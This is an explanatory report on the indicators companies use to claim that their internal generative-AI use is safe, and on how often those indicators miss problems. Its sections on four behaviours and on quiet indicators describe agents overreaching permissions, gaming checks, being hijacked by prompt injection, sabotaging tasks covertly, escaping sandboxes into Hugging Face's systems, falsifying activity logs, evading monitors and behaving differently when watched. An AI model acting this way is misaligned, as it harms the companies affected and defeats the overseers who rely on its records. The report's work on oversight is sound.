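# What companies measure when they claim their internal use of generative AI is safe

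## Internal AI use, safety claims and the behaviour in question

Internal AI use is a company's use of artificial intelligence in its own work, including testing and research, as distinct from the AI products it sells. Companies that make internal use of generative AI (models that produce text, code or images on request) tell directors, customers and investors that the use is safe, and support the claim with indicators. An indicator is a figure that a company tracks regularly and treats as evidence about risk or performance, such as the number of AI incidents in a quarter or the share of staff who have finished a training course. How well an indicator supports the claim depends on what it counts and what the AI systems can do.

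The idea of internal AI use comes from writing about the companies that develop AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) used the term "internal deployment" for AI systems that run inside the companies developing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal AI use" to mean developers' use of models in their research, development and operations, including internal testing. The idea also applies to companies that buy their models, such as a bank or a telephone company. The main difference is that a developer often uses its newest models for its own work before anyone outside the company can use them.

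### From answers to actions

In the simplest kind of use, an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot and reads the summary, which has no further effect unless the employee acts on it. In a more integrated kind, the AI is part of a working process, but a person still approves its output. For example, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's human resources department uses its Copilot assistant to summarise employees' enquiries and draft replies, drawing on a knowledge base that covers 120 countries, and human advisers review and finalise the responses.

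An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, editing files or sending messages, over many steps. COSO, a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives a modest example of an agent, one that matches accounting entries and posts a match by itself when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. The American bank BNY has gone much further. According to Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), these "digital employees" have logins, email addresses and human managers, and they work on payment remediation and code repair. At AI developers, agents write code, run experiments, and help to train, evaluate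 and monitor other models.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a shift from systems "saying the wrong thing" to systems "doing the wrong thing". A person reads a chatbot's output before it has any effect, so "safe" mostly means that the answer is accurate and that no confidential material leaked. An agent can act before anyone has read anything, and a correct end result does not show that it acted safely. For example, an agent may repair a failed payment with a password it had no right to use. To call an agent's work safe, a company also has to know whether the agent kept within its permissions, whether it did the work or merely satisfied the check on the work, whose instructions it followed, and whether its record of the work is accurate.

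Testing a model before launch only partly shows whether its internal use is safe. Microsoft attributes much of the risk of agents to how a company combines models and tools, how widely it sets their permissions, what the system retains in memory and how actions chain together over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. The persistence that lets such a model solve hard, open-ended problems also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions.

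In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox (the closed-off environment they ran in), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Charnock and colleagues list this incident alongside intrusions by Anthropic and Meta models during cybersecurity tests. All of these incidents happened during the developers' own testing, so they count as internal AI use.

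### Where companies claim safety

Companies use dashboards to tell their directors that internal use of generative AI is safe. COSO recommends that a company's AI committee receive regular reports on adoption, key risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses, and forward relevant information to the board. Companies make the same claim to investors in annual reports. Corporate customers send their suppliers security questionnaires, and some suppliers answer with a certificate from an outside auditor. AI developers also publish system cards, documents that accompany a model and describe how the developer tested it.

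Companies often word their safety claims in general terms. In the shareholder letter that opens BNY's *Annual Report 2025*, chief executive Robin Vince wrote, "We are deploying AI smartly and safely". The letter also mentions a "secure-by-design framework". Its figures on AI cover scale and training: 160 AI solutions in production, 134 digital employees, and 171,000 hours of AI learning in the year. Shareholders cannot tell from these figures whether the deployment is safe, though the bank may well have better evidence than it prints in the letter.

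Microsoft makes a narrower claim about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that many of its engineers use. A few teams piloted it, and the company released it more widely "once no significant risks were identified from early deployments". This describes a test that Copilot could have failed, but the case study gives no threshold for "significant" and does not list the risks that the pilot teams looked for.

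OpenAI has made a more exact claim about the agents that write code inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (each the full record of an agent's steps on one task) over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The claim covers only the coding work that the monitor read.

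Outsiders have little evidence to check such statements against. When a product misbehaves in public, customers and journalists notice, and the company has a reason to respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no comparable signals.

### Use, control and outcome

Companies tend to report three kinds of indicators side by side. Indicators of use measure how much AI a company runs and who uses it, indicators of control measure whether a safeguard is in place, and indicators of outcome measure whether something went wrong.

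All three appear on one AT&T web page about 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which promises "highly secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The table sorts AT&T's figures, those of other companies and some of the sample metrics that COSO offers to practitioners. COSO arranges its own metrics by the job the AI does.

| Kind | Published examples | COSO's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
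| Use | AT&T: 27 billion tokens (word fragments) a day from its internal AI platform. Microsoft: 72% of human resources advisers use Copilot each month | Adoption rates |
| Control | AT&T: a registry that tracks every AI deployment in production; a compulsory course before staff can open the internal generative AI tools | Training completion; share of data-transformation rules with automated tests |
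| Outcome | AT&T: 80% fewer code-quality issues in AI-assisted software teams. OpenAI: no real conversation at the highest severity | Data leakage incidents; rate of invented content in a sample of outputs; reversed transactions |

A use figure measures exposure. When it rises, there are more occasions for something to go wrong, but it doesn't measure how many ended badly. A control figure is better evidence, though a company can have a complete registry of its agents while one of them exceeds its permissions every day. Only an outcome indicator, such as the number of data leaks, is direct evidence of whether anything went wrong. A company will report zero leaks if it had none, but also if it has no way to notice them, so the indicator's value depends on how much of the relevant activity it covers (its coverage) and the share of bad events in that activity that it flags (its detection rate).

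Outcome figures are also limited by the tool that produces them. AT&T's 80% drop comes from static analysis, software that inspects code without running it. The drop is good evidence of fewer defects of the types the software checks for, but it doesn't measure whether the AI changed a file it should have left alone.

Some figures are hard to classify, such as the count of blocked prompts that COSO suggests. A rise in that count might mean that a filter is working, that more employees are trying to paste in customer data, or only that more employees are using the tool.

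### Four behaviours

An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what its users and operators intend for reasons beyond a lack of skill. Researchers categorise misaligned behaviour in various ways. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated workplace scenarios, uses seven categories. Four behaviours are particularly important for a company's indicators because each leaves different traces.

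Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds its permission or scope to finish its task. Suppose a finance agent has to reconcile supplier invoices, and can read the purchase ledger but not change it. It finds an administrator's password in a shared settings file, logs in and corrects the entries. Even if every correction is accurate, this is overreach because the agent had no authority to make them. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test suite in which attackers try to provoke such breaches, also judges agents by whether they had authorisation, regardless of how hard the task was.

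Gaming the check, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means satisfying a test or measure without doing the work it stands for. For example, a customer-service agent with a 24-hour target sends each complainant a holding reply and closes the ticket, so the dashboard shows every complaint dealt with on time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to 2016. It also describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark that measures reward hacking by giving coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Reward hacking is a problem for anyone who relies on indicators such as pass rates or closing times, because an agent can game those too.

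Hijacking, technically called prompt injection, happens when an outsider steers an agent by planting instructions in what it reads. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white type on a white page, telling a recruitment agent to email the shortlist and the salary bands to an outside address. The agent would send the email from its own account, with a valid login, even though its model may behave well in every other respect. Microsoft's security response centre continued to receive frequent reports of prompt injection in 2025, with notable growth around coding agents and with attacks hidden in audio, images and QR codes.

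Concealed sabotage is deliberately harming a task, or underperforming at it, while hiding the fact. For example, a company might ask an agent to compare the system it runs on with a cheaper replacement, and the agent might leave out the test cases on which the replacement did best, then report that it ran them all. Zhang and colleagues treat sabotage and deception as separate categories, but this behaviour involves both. The deception makes it hard to count. The Decoder also distinguished "scheming" from simple error when it covered a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Scheming is when an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The study also found signs that models can detect when they are being tested, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

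The frequency of such behaviour varies widely between models. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models in 35 simulated office scenarios, running each scenario 25 times per model. Each scenario combined a threat to the agent's goals, such as a planned shutdown, with an opportunity for misconduct. Misconduct rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero throughout. Because the scenarios were designed to tempt the agents, the results do not show how often misconduct occurs in ordinary office work. They do suggest that switching models can change a company's exposure.

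A single incident can combine several of the behaviours. In the Hugging Face case, according to *AI Safety* (2026), the agents were supposed to carry out attacks in a cybersecurity exercise and collect an answer from each. They gamed the check by calculating the answers without performing the attacks, then breaking into Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked and how to make the answers look legitimate. Along the way they overreached, using a software flaw to gain administrator-level access that nobody had granted them. They also found ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. This concealment covered up the cheating and unauthorised access rather than helping to spoil the task.

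Plain error differs from overreach. COSO describes a tool for extracting discount terms from supplier contracts that misread the unfamiliar phrasing of a new template as "no discount". The tool was attempting the right job by permitted means, and a more skilful model would probably have got it right. Greater skill does not prevent overreach, and may help an agent find the password sooner.

It is not always clear whether misconduct comes from a model's values or from a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues try to tell the two apart by asking four yes-or-no questions about a model's written reasoning: whether the model noticed the threat, noticed the opening for misconduct, recognised that using the opening would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. If all four answers are yes, the misconduct points to a failure of values. If fewer are, the model may have lacked the ability to understand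 its situation, or its written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. Companies rarely have evidence this clear. *AI Safety* also describes an incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent treated an unrelated code repository as part of what it was authorised to work on. The permission records would show the same violation whether the agent misunderstood its authority or overstepped it.

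### The risks that companies had in mind

Most companies built their indicators for other purposes, chiefly privacy, security and the quality of output. In McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents named inaccuracy as a highly relevant AI risk and 72% named cybersecurity. COSO's examples show why companies focus on these risks. One assistant put non-public product plans into draft emails to customers, and another put undisclosed financial forecasts into a draft letter to shareholders. An accounting process failed to record a monthly expense after a supplier moved to quarterly billing, which delayed closing the books and contributed to an adjustment the following month. Such failures cost money and can break the law, and in most offices they are probably more common than sabotage. COSO also lists risks that apply to agents, including prompt injection and "excessive agency".

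Indicators designed for these risks will sometimes also detect the four behaviours. Data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text and files for sensitive material, might stop the recruitment agent's email because it contains salaries. But a monthly accuracy check on a sample of the finance agent's ledger entries would not flag anything, because the entries are correct.

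## How much a quiet indicator proves

A quiet indicator, meaning one that shows no bad events, is evidence of safety only if a bad event would probably have changed the figure. *CURA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, gives an extreme example. Two agents attempted the same 361 tasks, and the weaker one reported failure 142 times. The stronger one never reported failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were false. A company that ran the stronger agent and counted its reported failures would see zero every month, however many tasks failed.

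### From event to number

Four things have to happen before an agent's unwanted action adds one to a count. The company's systems record the activity, the indicator flags it, a person reviews the flag, and that person classes the event correctly. The overall chance of detection, d, is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

d = P(recorded) × P(flagged, if recorded) × P(reviewed, if flagged) × P(classed correctly, if reviewed)

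Suppose a company records 90% of what its agents do, and its monitor (a program that reads the records and flags suspect ones) flags half of the bad events in them. Staff review every flag, so that step has a probability of 1, but they mistake a fifth of the flagged bad events for harmless ones. Then d = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and nearly two thirds of bad events are left out of the figure. Perfect classification would raise d only to 0.45, because the monitor would still miss half of the bad events in the records.

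Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had trouble at several of these steps in 2026. Its models intruded into other companies' systems from an outside partner's test environments, which were connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of three intrusions to April. The company found them in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 past runs. That search missed a group of transcripts, one of which recorded a fourth intrusion, from January. The two victims Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

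When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the worst intrusion, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In separate work on training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. In July, Anthropic considered the three intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September, after a fuller analysis, it attributed them to misaligned behaviour, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. A count of misaligned behaviour based on the July classification would have been zero, even though Anthropic had already found all three intrusions.

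An independent test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides figures for two of the steps. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks actions) replaces human approval. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as clearing out old files without saying exactly which. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 142 actions that the classifier should have blocked, and the classifier blocked 27. About 51 of the 142 never reached the classifier, largely because auto mode let file edits through unchecked, so even a flawless classifier would have missed more than a third of them. Coverage was therefore about 0.64, the detection rate within it about 0.30, and the product 0.19.

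### Zero events and the rule of three

Even with a perfect detector, a run of zeros leaves some doubt, because a rare event may not have happened yet. If each of n independent sessions has the same probability p of going wrong, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this p is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

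*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 5%.

If an indicator catches only a fraction d of the sessions that go wrong, the probability that a session goes wrong and is detected is p × d. With zero detections in n sessions, the rule therefore limits p × d to about 3/n, and p to about 3/(n·d).

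Suppose a company has run 200,000 agent sessions and recorded no bad ones. The upper bound on the number of bad sessions is about 3 if d, the probability that a bad session is recorded, is 1, and about 60 if d is 0.05. The bound keeps rising as d falls, and below 0.000015 it no longer rules out that every session was bad. A tenfold increase in the number of sessions, n, would tighten the bound as much as a tenfold increase in d, but a company usually knows n exactly and may never have measured d.

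*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. If the company split its sessions equally among ten departments and a perfect detector found no bad sessions in any of them, each department's bound would be about 3 bad sessions. Adding these bounds would give about 30 for the whole company, whereas pooling the data would give about 3.

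### What silence does to a prior belief

The rule of three uses nothing but the count. A director usually knows something else, such as what happened at similar companies, and Bayes' rule combines that knowledge with the silence. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10% chance that one bad event happened last quarter and a 90% chance that none did, and that the indicator never gives false alarms. If the indicator stays quiet, the chance that a bad event happened is

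0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

With d = 0.36, this comes to about 6.6%, so the quiet indicator has lowered the director's estimate by roughly a third. With d = 0.02, it is about 9.8%, and the director has learned almost nothing. Lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% requires a d of about 0.91.

| Chance of detection, d | Upper bound on bad sessions per 200,000, after none detected | Chance of one undetected bad event, from a 10% prior |
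|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.36 | 8 | 6.6% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 9.5% |
| 0.02 | 150 | 9.8% |

The 10% prior is open to objection because someone has to choose it. With a prior of 50%, the same silence at d = 0.36 leaves a 39% chance of a bad event. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that avoiding the choice is worse. Priors meant to carry no information can produce conflicting results when the count is zero, and a cautious upper bound can lead to a bad decision later if someone treats it as the best estimate. A company that budgets for 60 bad sessions because the bound is 60 has made this mistake. It is better for the director to state the prior and the reasons for it, so that colleagues can dispute them.

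### False alarms and the reviewers' workload

Real indicators do give false alarms, and when bad events are rare, most flags are false. Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 sessions are bad, and that the monitor flags half of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers receive 10 real cases and about 2,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 200 is real. At ten minutes a flag, the review takes about 335 hours, which is full-time work for two people if the sessions cover a month.

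A company can reduce false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. Adding a slower second check, in which the classifier reasons about whatever the filter stopped, cut this to 0.4%. It also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

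A company can keep a sensitive monitor and accept the workload, but tired reviewers who have seen hundreds of harmless flags may start dismissing new ones too quickly. A change that raises the chance of a flag can therefore lower the chance of a correct review.

At a large developer, people can't read all the flags. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first pass picked out 9.2 million. At one minute each, one person would need more than 75 working years to read them, so the company had Claude read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, but its strength depends on how often Claude misses a real case.

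### When sessions are not independent

The rule of three treats 200,000 sessions as 200,000 independent chances to see a failure. Agents in one company often share a model, permissions and instructions, so one fault can repeat across thousands of sessions. All four Anthropic incidents came from environments built by the same partner, and in one incident, four runs of the same exercise attacked the same real company. If a monitor can't recognise a fault that all the sessions share, it will miss every occurrence, and the number of independent trials will be closer to one than to 200,000.

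Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 72, and the bound is closer to 4%.

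Such clustering occurred in a test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.05% of the attempts succeeded with safeguards on. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios. It did so in only 18, so some scenarios were much weaker than others. A stronger attacker succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios, which shows that the bound applies only to the kind of attack tested.

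Independence also fails if a model behaves differently under observation. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model to study this. They gave it the goal of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of behaving differently when watched. They then trained it in three simulated jobs and rewarded it for good work and for following company policy. In one job, the policy was to sell every customer the expensive plan, even those who needed only the free one. Because every training session was monitored, a model that always complied would earn the same reward as one that complied only when watched.

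Before this training, the model followed the policies 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A comparison model without the implanted traits did not develop this habit in two of the three jobs, and in the third its reasoning was mostly about following the policy. So the experiment shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen this behaviour in a model already disposed to it, but it doesn't show how common that disposition is.

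For the company with d = 0.36, such a model could make the first of the three multiplied numbers too high. That number should be the share of bad sessions that the company records, and the company's 90% is the share of all sessions. If four fifths of the bad sessions occur in the unrecorded tenth, the company records only 20% of them, and d falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The upper bound then rises from about 8 bad sessions to about 38, although nothing the company can see has changed.

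### Planting known cases

A company can estimate d by planting bad cases and counting how many reach the final figure. For example, it might have a test agent open a file outside its permissions in 50 sessions scattered through a normal month, without telling the reviewers which ones. If 18 of the 50 appear in the incident count, the estimate of d is 0.36. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.50, so the upper bound on bad sessions is between 6 and 12.

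Inserting a fake record directly into the log tests the monitor and the reviewers, but not whether the company would have recorded such activity if it were real. Planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones can test the people who approve agents' actions in the same way.

Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what its user wanted. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different behaviours and a sample of 52 is small. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An artificial theft of passwords doesn't have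 this ambiguity. The 52 real cases may themselves have been easier to catch than average, since they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which excludes any that everyone missed.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the miss rate on ambiguous requests was 81%. The estimated d for the same product therefore ranges from 0.94 to 0.19, depending on which cases the testers chose. A later set of artificial attacks by the testing company Apollo Research had a 7% miss rate, which Anthropic warns against reading as the rate on real traffic. OpenAI's monitor caught every case in a test of planted sabotage, but the company cautioned, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that the task was easier than real deployment in several respects. A perfect score also has a margin of error. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches 100 out of 100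 planted cases could still miss up to 3% of cases of that kind.

A live agent may recognise a planted temptation as a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model identified many alignment tests as tests and then generally behaved unusually well. In a broader study covered by The Decoder, Needham and colleagues showed nine models a selection of 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and the models could often tell which were which.

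Planted cases also cover only the failures that someone thought of. Before the intrusions, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. It has since added one. Companies can supplement planted cases by replaying real incidents through their monitors, as Anthropic did with its own incidents. The monitor that had flagged about 1% of the actions in the worst transcript flagged about half when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning.

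## Which indicators companies adopt and what standards and laws require

Surveys give only a rough picture of which indicators companies use. The large surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly asked which AI risks companies manage and which safeguards they have, so we have to infer from the answers which figures companies track.

### What the surveys found

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI Trust Maturity Survey, the survey of about 500 organisations mentioned earlier. The consulting firm McKinsey ran it between December 2025 and January 2026, in partnership with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment, and none were from China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes more of the survey's results, so it and McKinsey's publication are one source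 of evidence.

McKinsey rated each organisation's "responsible AI" practices on a four-level scale. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them. At level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 they are comprehensive and fully operational. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Controls on agents lagged, with only about 30% of organisations reaching level 3, and the results for strategy and governance were similar.

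Respondents also reported which risks they considered relevant and which their organisations were actively mitigating. The survey did not ask about indicators; the last column of the table adds one that would suit each risk.

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | A suitable indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | Error rate in a sample of outputs |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | Security incidents |
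| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | Policy violations |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | Data-leak alerts |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | Copyright complaints |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | Actions outside an agent's permissions |

The gap of 15 percentage points for autonomous or unintended actions, the category closest to overreach, is the widest for any of the 15 risks in the survey. Some respondents may have considered this risk irrelevant because their companies had no agents. In a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 22% of those from smaller ones, were using agents at scale (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). But a lack of agents doesn't explain why companies that consider the risk relevant leave it unmitigated.

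The accounting and consulting firm EY got much more positive results in autumn 2025, when it surveyed 975 top executives for its Responsible AI Pulse. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 85% said their companies were implementing continuous monitoring of agents, and 80% a process for escalating unexpected agent behaviour.

EY's 85% is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 29%. The two firms asked different questions of different people, and "continuous monitoring" could mean anything from an alert when an agent crashes to a second AI model that reads every trajectory. The surveys must also define AI problems differently, since 99% of EY's respondents reported financial losses from AI risks while only 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. McKinsey chose respondents involved in AI governance or investment, so their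 answers are probably the better guide to what companies do.

Another reason for caution is that only 12% of the executives EY surveyed could match all five AI risks it listed with the right controls. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%, while about a quarter of chief information and technology officers got all five right. An executive who failed this test may still know whether the company monitors its agents, but is poorly placed to judge whether the monitoring would catch anything.

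Both firms report that companies that invest more in AI governance get better business results, but both also sell advice on it, which gives them a conflict of interest. The correlation is also weak evidence that governance caused the success, because successful companies can afford more governance. The conflict of interest matters less for the ranking of risks, because neither firm has an obvious reason to rank inaccuracy above privacy.

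### How common each kind of indicator is

The EY survey comes closest to covering indicators directly. It included ten responsible-AI measures, and CIO Dive lists adherence metrics among the actions companies had taken. Such a metric might be the share of AI projects that went through a risk review before launch. Companies had adopted seven of the ten measures on average. For the three measures that EY breaks down by sector, adoption ranged from 61% to 80%. If adherence metrics are typical of the ten, roughly two thirds of these companies have them, but the average doesn't show the share for any single measure.

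Measuring AI's business impact is apparently less common. Tinkoff and colleagues classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of their company's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. These respondents were twice as likely as the others to report a defined process for quantifying the impact of AI projects, so at most about half of the others can have reported one.

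On this evidence, the likely order is as follows:

1. Figures on policies, training and reviews. Only 11% of organisations in McKinsey's survey had no responsible-AI policy, and most companies in EY's had probably adopted some measure of adherence.
2. Error rates and other figures on the quality of output.
3. Counts of security incidents, followed by counts of privacy breaches and data leaks.
4. Figures on what agents do without authority.

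The first place is the least certain, because a company can have a policy without counting who follows it. The rest of the order assumes that companies measure the risks they mitigate, which is only partly true. A law firm can reduce inaccuracy by having a solicitor read every AI-written draft, but not record how many errors the solicitor finds. Data loss prevention software, on the other hand, counts alerts automatically, even if nobody at the company chose that indicator. Data-leak counts may therefore be more common than the mitigation figures suggest, and error rates less common.

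The department in charge also influences which indicators a company adopts. In McKinsey's survey, primary responsibility for AI governance lay most often with information security (21% of organisations), followed by risk and compliance (19%) and dedicated AI governance roles (17%). A security team already has alert queues and incident counts, so the easiest option is to add an "AI" label to them. It has no existing metric for agents that pass a test without doing the work. Among respondents, 36% said gaps in responsible-AI tools and controls kept them from using agents at full scale.

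Comparing companies is even harder. Stanford HAI found that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability. Two banks can both report fewer AI privacy events but define "event" differently.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate attests

A standard could in principle set the definitions. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents said the technical standard ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible-AI practices, and 33% said the same of another, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More respondents named the European Union's data protection law (60%) and its AI Act (43%).

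The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. Companies can adopt the standard whether they develop AI or only use it.

The clause on measurement requires the organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. The organisation must keep records as evidence. Other clauses require internal audits and regular reviews by top management. An annex lists controls, which include monitoring AI systems in operation and keeping event logs, and a company must give written reasons for omitting any control. The standard does not prescribe an error rate, a leak count or a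 minimum detection rate.

Suppose a company chooses two indicators: the share of staff who have finished an AI course and the number of AI incidents that staff report. It defines both, calculates them every quarter, shows them to senior managers and acts when course completion falls. This could satisfy the measurement clause, but neither figure would change if the finance agent from the earlier example used the administrator's password. An auditor might object, because the company also has to assess the risks of its AI and use methods that give valid results. How strongly the auditor objects depends on their judgement and on whether the company's risk assessment mentioned agents with access to passwords.

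A certification body issues a certificate after auditing a company's management system, and returns for regular surveillance audits. The certificate means that the management system conformed to the standard, within a stated scope, on the evidence the auditors sampled. A certified company has at least assigned responsibilities, written down its risks and kept records that an outsider has examined, but the certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe.

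A certificate's scope matters especially for internal AI use. A software supplier might certify the management system for the AI product it sells but leave out the coding agents its engineers use. A customer who receives the certificate in reply to a security questionnaire would have to read the scope statement to notice the omission, and would still need the indicators to judge the supplier's internal use.

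### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies against it, so a company's claim to follow it is self-reported.

The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. To map, a company identifies the risks of an AI system in the setting where it will run. To measure, it selects metrics for those risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. It regularly reassesses whether the metrics are appropriate and existing controls work, with help from people who were not front-line developers of the system. To manage, it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to run the system at all.

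For the finance agent, a company might map the risk that the agent changes the ledger without authority, then measure it by counting changes made through accounts the agent shouldn't be able to use. If the company can't tell from its login records whether a person or an agent used an account, it would have to document that it can't measure this risk. That entry is very useful to a director, because a dashboard that lists "unauthorised changes by agents: not measured" is much harder to misread than one that omits the subject or shows a zero.

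NIST's framework lets each company choose its metrics and decide how much risk to tolerate. This is reasonable because a hospital and an advertising agency face different risks, and a fixed list of metrics would soon be out of date. But it also means that two companies can follow the framework faithfully and produce figures that can't be compared.

Even a company that wants to measure agents well may lack a good method. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports an argument by Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at the Brookings Institution, that the usual evaluation methods come from the physical world, where variables are static, deterministic and traceable, whereas some AI systems behave differently under evaluation. Errors also compound when one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, if five agents work in sequence and each independently makes a serious error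 in 2% of cases, about 9.6% of cases will contain at least one serious error. A company that reports each agent's error rate separately would show only the 2% rates.

### Legal duties of ordinary companies

Few laws require an ordinary company to measure how its internal AI behaves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the most common influence in McKinsey's survey, indirectly gives companies a strong reason to count leaks of personal data, whether a person or an agent caused them. A company must document every breach of personal data. It must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If nobody notices a leak, the company neither reports nor records it.

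The EU's AI Act places more direct duties on "deployers" (organisations that use an AI system in their work) of high-risk systems. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities.

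Companies don't have to comply with these rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin.

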